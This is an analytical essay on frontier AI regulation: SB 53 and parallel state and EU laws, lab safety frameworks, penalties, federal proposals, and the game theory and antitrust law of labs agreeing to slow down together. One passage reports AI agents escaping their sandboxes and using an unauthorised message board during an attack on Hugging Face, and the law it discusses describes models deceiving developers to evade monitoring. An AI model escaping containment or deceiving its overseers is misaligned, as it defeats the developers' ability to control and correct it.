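In September 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, after vetoing a more ambitious bill on frontier models in 2024. The law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

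A large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the dangers of internal deployment. If it materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

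SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. These thresholds are much lower than OpenAI's for severe harm, which start at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars.

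Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. There are four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to model weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
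- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests meant to provoke such behaviour do not count.

The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify as a reportable incident. It caused no known injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably depend on the rule about deception. The agents escaped their sandboxes and used an unauthorised message board, but lawyers could argue about whether they were deceiving OpenAI and how much the danger had grown. This legal uncertainty made little difference because OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it, but a lab that preferred to stay silent might have a fair argument that the law allowed it to.

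The whistleblower protection may prove more useful than the reporting rules. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A lab can't punish them for reporting a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They can also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic's reporting channels cover only breaches of its policy, so the law gives the company's safety staff another option.

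Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously, update them every month on what the company has done, and share the reports with directors every quarter. OpenAI's directors might have welcomed that last requirement in 2023, when they felt that management was telling them too little. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that reporting a danger contributed to it, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

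SB 53 does not list journalists or outside researchers among the people an employee can warn. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn said the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. The law's special protection might cover a warning to the right manager but would not obviously cover the work with outsiders. Before the bill passed, legislators removed protection for contractors and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

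That maximum applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A large developer risks a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not let the state stop a lab from training or releasing a model.

### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

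The three state laws use almost the same definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard. The European Union's AI Act covers far more than frontier models, so the table includes only its rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
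|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; fines possible a year later |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Outside check | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Annual audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
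| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York requires a little more detail than California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California only requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, which large developers will pay for. These developers can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names their main owners and contacts, but the office doesn't have to decide that a model is safe before they can operate it.

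New York's legislators originally planned a tougher law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final version also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection.

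From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the lab can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the same start date for the audits.

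The lab still selects and pays its auditor, who checks only whether the lab complied with the law and its own framework. The auditor could therefore find full compliance with a framework that offers little protection.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, but the Act applies to all of them.

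Signatories to the safety chapter agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, as developers do under the American laws. But they must give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, and the Commission can demand further safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. SB 53 gives no official comparable power.

### When the lab writes its own rule

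Penalising a lab for departing from its framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose one lab promises at least twelve weeks of testing before each release, and another promises testing "appropriate to the risk". If both test for three weeks, only the first has clearly broken its promise. A company's lawyers will see that the more specific promise carries more legal risk.

SB 53 limits this problem by requiring every large developer to address the same ten subjects, but it sets few standards for what they write. For example, a lab must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but could apparently comply by saying that it rarely uses them.

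Anthropic published its legal document under SB 53, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It had supported the law, partly because it left companies flexibility in how they implemented their safety measures. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that the company also praised the law for ensuring that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months after publishing the framework, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because the promise was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate, voluntary document. Even if the promise had been in the legal framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

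OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers both California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers harmful manipulation, a risk in the EU Code that is not among the three areas OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework. But no state law requires a lab to halt development, so a lab can leave a promise like OpenAI's rule for Critical models in its voluntary policy alone.

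A company can have legitimate reasons for keeping two documents. Regulators need precise answers, and the company may set itself more ambitious goals if missing one doesn't break the law. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, is more critical, saying Anthropic has shown that it will submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real". At the least, having two documents makes it harder for employees and the public to know which promises anyone can enforce.

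A prosecutor might still be able to use the voluntary document. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and the voluntary policies seem to fit that definition. A court would have to decide whether a company can choose which of its documents counts as its framework. SB 53 also forbids a lab from making misleading statements anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

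### A fine compared with a delay

In the earlier illustration, a six-week delay cost a lab with revenue of $65 billion a year about $750 million. Suppose the lab's framework requires that delay, the lab releases its model anyway, and all three states impose their maximum penalty for a single repeat violation. The lab would pay

$1 million + $3 million + $3 million = $7 million.

That is less than 1% of the cost of the delay, and slightly less than the lab earns in an hour. Prosecutors might argue that one decision involved several violations, but California would need 750 violations, each fined at the maximum rate, to match the cost of the delay. Even the $30 million penalty that New York gave up would have been 4% of that cost.

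The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Three per cent of $65 billion is $1.95 billion, so a lab that saw more than about a 38% chance of paying the maximum would expect to lose less by accepting the delay. But the Commission calculates the percentage from the previous year's turnover, and frontier labs grow very fast. If the same lab had earned $10 billion the year before, its maximum fine would be $300 million, and even a certain fine would cost it less than the delay.

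A lab that breaks the law risks more than a fine. An official finding that it broke its own safety rules would damage its reputation more than a critic's complaint would, and could help people who sue it for harm. Directors may also take a legal duty more seriously than a company policy. These effects could easily matter more than $7 million, but they depend on somebody detecting the breach and a prosecutor bringing a case.

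### Allegations and inquiries

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made one of the first public allegations under the law. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to Fortune, the group claimed that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied.

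The allegation came from a campaign group, which can't bring a case itself. The dispute also shows how much a lab can gain from unclear drafting. A judge would have to interpret a sentence that OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI would be well placed to explain what it meant.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. Opening an inquiry does not mean the agency has found that any lab did something wrong. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It might apply the same reasoning to a lab that breaks a safety promise no AI law covers.

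The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, interview staff and evaluate a model itself. A request for information does not imply wrongdoing, but it may still be valuable because a company can be fined just for giving a false answer. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, has to take the answers to its questionnaire on trust.

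### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January, Amodei proposed federal rules much stronger than the state laws. Amodei set out five principles, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describe in more detail:

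1. **Risk assessment.** A lab would assess the dangers before training a new model and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a regulator could block a release.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** A lab would have to let them check on site whether it followed its safety rules.
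4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. **Pacing.** A lab would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

The last principle closely resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic withdrew in February, except that a regulator would enforce it and Anthropic's American rivals would have to obey it too. Including rivals is consistent with Jared Kaplan's argument that binding Anthropic alone made no sense. The principle also goes well beyond requiring labs to follow their own frameworks, because somebody outside the lab would decide whether the lab could continue.

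In June, Anthropic had published a less demanding plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which labs would publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop labs from choosing a lenient one. That could bring American audits closer to the reformed system in Gujarat.

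A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. OpenAI also wanted common standards for the industry. Amodei's plan mostly governs how fast labs develop AI and what they must check along the way, whereas OpenAI's would limit how capable the systems become. One advantage of a capability limit is that a lab can't satisfy it just by completing paperwork. But regulators would need a way to measure intelligence beyond the human level, and labs already struggle to tell whether a model has reached much lower thresholds.

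### Objections and replies

Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts embedded evaluators, and it plans to test a shorter waiting period. A law requiring all this would therefore demand more change from its rivals, and a new company might struggle to afford it. The state laws address this by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue from most duties, though California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The waiting period is also poorly suited to protecting incumbents, because it most disadvantages the lab whose newest model would speed up its research most. Amodei's plan could thus hurt Anthropic as well as help it, and the company's commercial interest is more a reason to examine the plan's details than to reject it.

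Regulators could also make mistakes, blocking a safe model or approving a dangerous one. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, would require labs to disclose their safety practices but would not regulate how they develop the technology. Anyone harmed could sue under existing law. This would avoid locking in poor rules while experts still disagree about the danger. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no lab could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawsuits alone are not enough.

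The risk of error is a stronger objection to some of Amodei's principles than to others. A mistaken 90-day wait ends after 90 days unless the regulator extends it, but a mistaken block on training until safety improves could last much longer. The power to impose such a block therefore needs clearer criteria and a quick way to appeal.

President Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up. Amodei replies that the United States can protect its lead by restricting China's access to chips, which would give American labs time to be careful. This answer is coherent as long as the restrictions work, but it is weaker if Chinese labs can rent computing power abroad, steal model weights or learn enough from American models to close the gap. Amodei wants measures against all three.

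Some critics think his plan is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would avoid some arguments about whether safeguards were good enough. But officials would have to define the banned systems before anyone built one, and the objection about foreign rivals would be harder to answer.

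The federal government may also override state laws. Ball's proposal would bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years, so that companies would not face dozens of conflicting rules. Conflicting rules are a reasonable concern for AI regulation in general, but much less so for frontier safety, where the three states have adopted nearly the same law. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law on catastrophic risks only with rules at least as strong as the strongest in its own proposal. In November, Amodei added that states should remain free to go further in most areas. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave labs with fewer enforceable commitments than they have now.

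## Agreements among labs to slow down together

A federal law like the one Dario Amodei proposed would make every American lab slow down at once. Until Congress passes one, a lab that fears losing ground can promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do too. Anthropic made such a promise in June 2026. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses it as a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because at least one rival will always refuse. Game theory helps show when such pessimism is right.

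### A game for two labs

Suppose two labs must each choose to race or to pace, meaning to slow capability gains so that safety work can keep up. The numbers below are invented and measure how much a lab values each outcome, counting both its profits and its safety.

| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| **A lab that paces gets** | 4 | 0 |
| **A lab that races gets** | 3 | 2 |

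Both labs like joint pacing best, with a payoff of 4 each, but a lab that paces alone gets nothing. A lab that races gets 3 if the other paces and 2 if the other races too. If *p* is the chance that the other lab will pace, pacing brings an average of 4*p* and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better only if *p* is above two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pace expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races even though it would rather that both held back.

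Neither lab wants to cheat a partner that really is pacing, since a lab gets 3 by racing alone and 4 when both pace. Their only problem is doubt about whether the other will pace, and "we will if you will" can work if each lab can see the other start. A penalty can work even without trust. If the penalty for racing is more than 2, a lone racer gets less than 1 and two racers get less than 0 each, so pacing is the better choice whatever the other lab does.

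If a lone racer instead gets 5, perhaps because the first lab to build a very powerful model takes most of the market, racing brings an average of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is always more than the 4*p* from pacing. Even a lab that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing, so reassurance no longer helps, but a penalty above 2 for racing still makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does.

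If the labs face this second choice every month, catching a cheat quickly can partly replace a penalty. Suppose one lab races secretly from the start of a year. It gets 5 a month until its rival notices, and then both race and get 2 a month. If the secret lasts *n* months, the cheat gets a total of 5*n* + 2(12 − *n*), compared with 48 for pacing all year. The lab gains by cheating only if the secret lasts more than eight months. But a lab that expected to win the whole race sooner than that would have little reason to worry about the later months.

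A third lab can also undermine the agreement. In the first game, if its racing cut the value of joint pacing from 4 to less than 3, each of the other two labs would again do better by racing, whatever the other did. An agreement therefore needs visible compliance, a penalty for defecting, and the participation of every lab whose racing could undermine it.

The employees' July letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A lab would feel that pressure in either game, so it is hard to tell which one the real labs are playing.

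### What antitrust law forbids

Antitrust law may prevent labs from agreeing to slow down, even if they trust each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, without considering whether they did any good. A promise among rivals to delay their products looks very much like an agreement to limit output. Courts judge most other kinds of agreement under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

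A safety motive may not protect an agreement among labs from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, holding that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that safety arguments are unlikely to justify an agreement whose only purpose is to restrict production.

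Felstead assesses four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

- **Separate decisions.** Each lab pauses by its own choice, perhaps under public pressure. The legal risk is small because there is no agreement.
- **A contract.** The labs promise each other to pause if one of their models fails tests for dangerous abilities. The risk is considerable, and a court might well find the contract illegal *per se*.
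- **A shared auditor.** Each lab signs its own agreement with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any lab's model has failed. One lab's failure would still stop another lab's work, but an independent auditor with fixed tests would give the labs an argument for the rule of reason.
- **A legal requirement.** The labs pause because a law tells them to, which does not violate antitrust law.

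OpenAI once promised to stop competing with a lab close to AGI and start assisting it. That promise could also be hard to keep. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the other lab would presumably have to accept its help.

Some kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Labs can share incident reports and methods for making models safer, or test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their public models in 2025. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with one to fund safety research jointly while each lab sets its own timetable. A court would view the second very differently. Labs would still have to keep commercial plans out of these exchanges. Two labs that agreed not to undercut each other's prices would be fixing prices, even if they did it so that both could afford safety research.

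To trust a rival's conditional promise to slow down, a lab needs to know when the rival plans to start training its next model and when it plans to release it. But an antitrust lawyer would tell competitors not to exchange such plans.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and Google, accusing them of an illegal agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the four want to represent paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs rely largely on the public support that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis gave the essay on the day it appeared. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

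The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and praising an essay is weak evidence of one. Courts have refused to infer a conspiracy just because rivals behave alike. But a lawsuit can be expensive even for a company that wins, so it may discourage labs from talking to each other. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before it starts work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. That is true of the legally safer kinds of cooperation, but it doesn't settle whether the labs could agree on how fast to develop AI.

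Labs could also slow down in response to each other without making a deal. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded its own or another lab caught up. He did not want Anthropic to announce this, for legal reasons. Tech Trenches records that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google had begun releasing its Gemini 4 models by then, so Anthropic may have ignored the idea or may have decided that a rival had caught up. Outsiders cannot tell which when cooperation is unannounced, and OpenAI would have had the same difficulty telling whether Anthropic was holding back in return.

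### What government permission could change

In his September essay, Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted labs in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit how fast AI advances. As Holland & Knight describe it, such an agreement might require a developer whose model had a certain dangerous ability to pass agreed safety checks before going further. The labs could also limit the computing power they use for training or the help that AI gives in building new AI.

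Congress could protect such an agreement with a safe harbour, a rule that exempts companies from a law if they meet stated conditions. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives partial protection to joint research and to bodies that write technical standards. Courts must judge such activities under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government face lower damages. A promise to delay products would not easily count as either joint research or standard-setting.

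Permission from officials would be quicker but weaker. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. The labs also have little general guidance to rely on. Federal guidelines used to describe collaborations that the antitrust agencies would normally leave alone. The Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024, and the agencies had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

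The current administration has sent mixed signals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, criticised the withdrawal of the guidelines. He has also warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A cautious lab would probably want more than favourable remarks from officials before signing an agreement with its competitors.

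A court could also order a lab to slow down. In late September Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI said it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone would avoid the antitrust problem, but its rivals would not have to slow down.

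### What exists so far

None of the arrangements below commits a lab to slow down. They could still supply some of what a pacing agreement would need.

| Arrangement | Status | Is compliance visible? | What does defecting cost? | Who is missing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating since 2023 | Hardly; members share information privately | No known penalty | xAI and the Chinese labs |
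| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Perhaps, through tests and approved auditors | Undecided | Probably Meta and many open-model developers at first |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December | Partly, through outside auditors | Embarrassment | Foreign labs and smaller American ones |
| US–China dialogue | Announced in September 2026 | Only through reports of incidents | No known penalty | The labs themselves, since governments run it |

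The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports outside research through a safety fund. Its members have also had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, but Felstead finds very few public details of how the sharing works. The Forum is useful for spreading safety techniques and warnings, and it has kept to the kinds of cooperation that carry less legal risk. However, it has no publicly known rule against a member racing ahead.

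OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays the fullest account of the plan. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should meet their existing voluntary commitments, and approve independent auditors. In September the planners had not yet decided who could join or whether SAFA would run its own tests.

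Google, OpenAI and Anthropic initially tried to build a system with the government. The White House drafted an order for a public-private body but stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. It then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without government oversight.

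That omission matters because the planners modeled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Federal law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel members and is supervised by a government agency. A lab, however, could leave SAFA or never join. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). SAFA could help most with visibility, since approved auditors using the same tests would make the labs' claims easier to compare.

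Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of protection. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the results. The Accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

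CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committees meet. Outsiders should be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they may learn little about the findings, which go to the company's own board. The Accord covers the leading American labs better than SAFA would, but a company could satisfy every layer of it and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

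Europeans and Canadians have tried a wider agreement. In November, six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the promises would be enforced.

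Only the US–China dialogue includes the governments of the two leading AI countries. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the channel as a step towards further cooperation. The channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but neither government would learn from it how fast the other country's labs were moving.

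### The case against slowing together

Companies that agree to compete less usually benefit at their customers' expense. If the labs slowed down together, subscribers might pay the same for models that improved more slowly, and each lab could save money without falling behind the others. People would also wait longer for the benefits of AI. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later.

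An agreement could even weaken safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Labs that settled on a common safety standard might likewise stop trying to exceed it. As aicentral argues, a company that helps set the threshold for releasing a model also gains influence over whether a competitor's model can pass. Some people in the industry already worry that SAFA will shut out developers of open models.

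These objections are weaker against a short agreement that has a public purpose and that an outside authority can end. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels would let researchers greatly reduce the danger, because models are now capable enough to be studied for these problems. If he is right, customers would get something valuable in return for the delay. But the companies should not be the only judges of whether the delay is still worthwhile.

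Members of an agreement can slow down safely only for roughly as long as it would take the best outside lab to catch up. After that, they have to bring that lab in or speed up again. The American labs are so close in capability that a deal without Meta or xAI might not last long. Members may have more time before Chinese labs catch up, particularly if export controls keep advanced chips from those labs, but the controls also make China harder to recruit. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while protecting the American lead. The state newspaper China Daily compared his plan to a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

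The hardest practical problem is verifying what happens in training. For example, rivals know the dates of Anthropic's latest delay only from Anthropic itself. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, but a rival deciding whether to give up several months of progress would want much better evidence.

Evaluators embedded in each lab could help verify an agreement to slow down by confirming when a training run began and how much computing power it used, without passing technical secrets to the other labs. Yonadav Shavit proposed a more mechanical check in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and inspectors would test whether the copies matched the lab's description of the run. The inspectors would also have to know where the chips were, or a lab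 could train its model on hidden ones.

Both methods work best for a single huge training run. Labs also improve their models through better algorithms, many smaller runs and research done by AI. Because a lab can shift computing power between models, as OpenAI did in August, evaluators would have to track the total across all of them. They would also have to decide which research counted as safety work, and that decision would be much easier to dispute than a start date.

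Monitoring, even if perfect, does not penalize a lab that breaks the agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervision because supervisors get results only when serious government penalties back them up. That is a little too strong, since in the first game seeing a rival slow down is enough to keep a lab to the deal. In the second game it may not be enough, especially if a lab thinks it is close to a decisive lead. When it isn't, only a penalty that the labs can't waive themselves will keep them to the deal.
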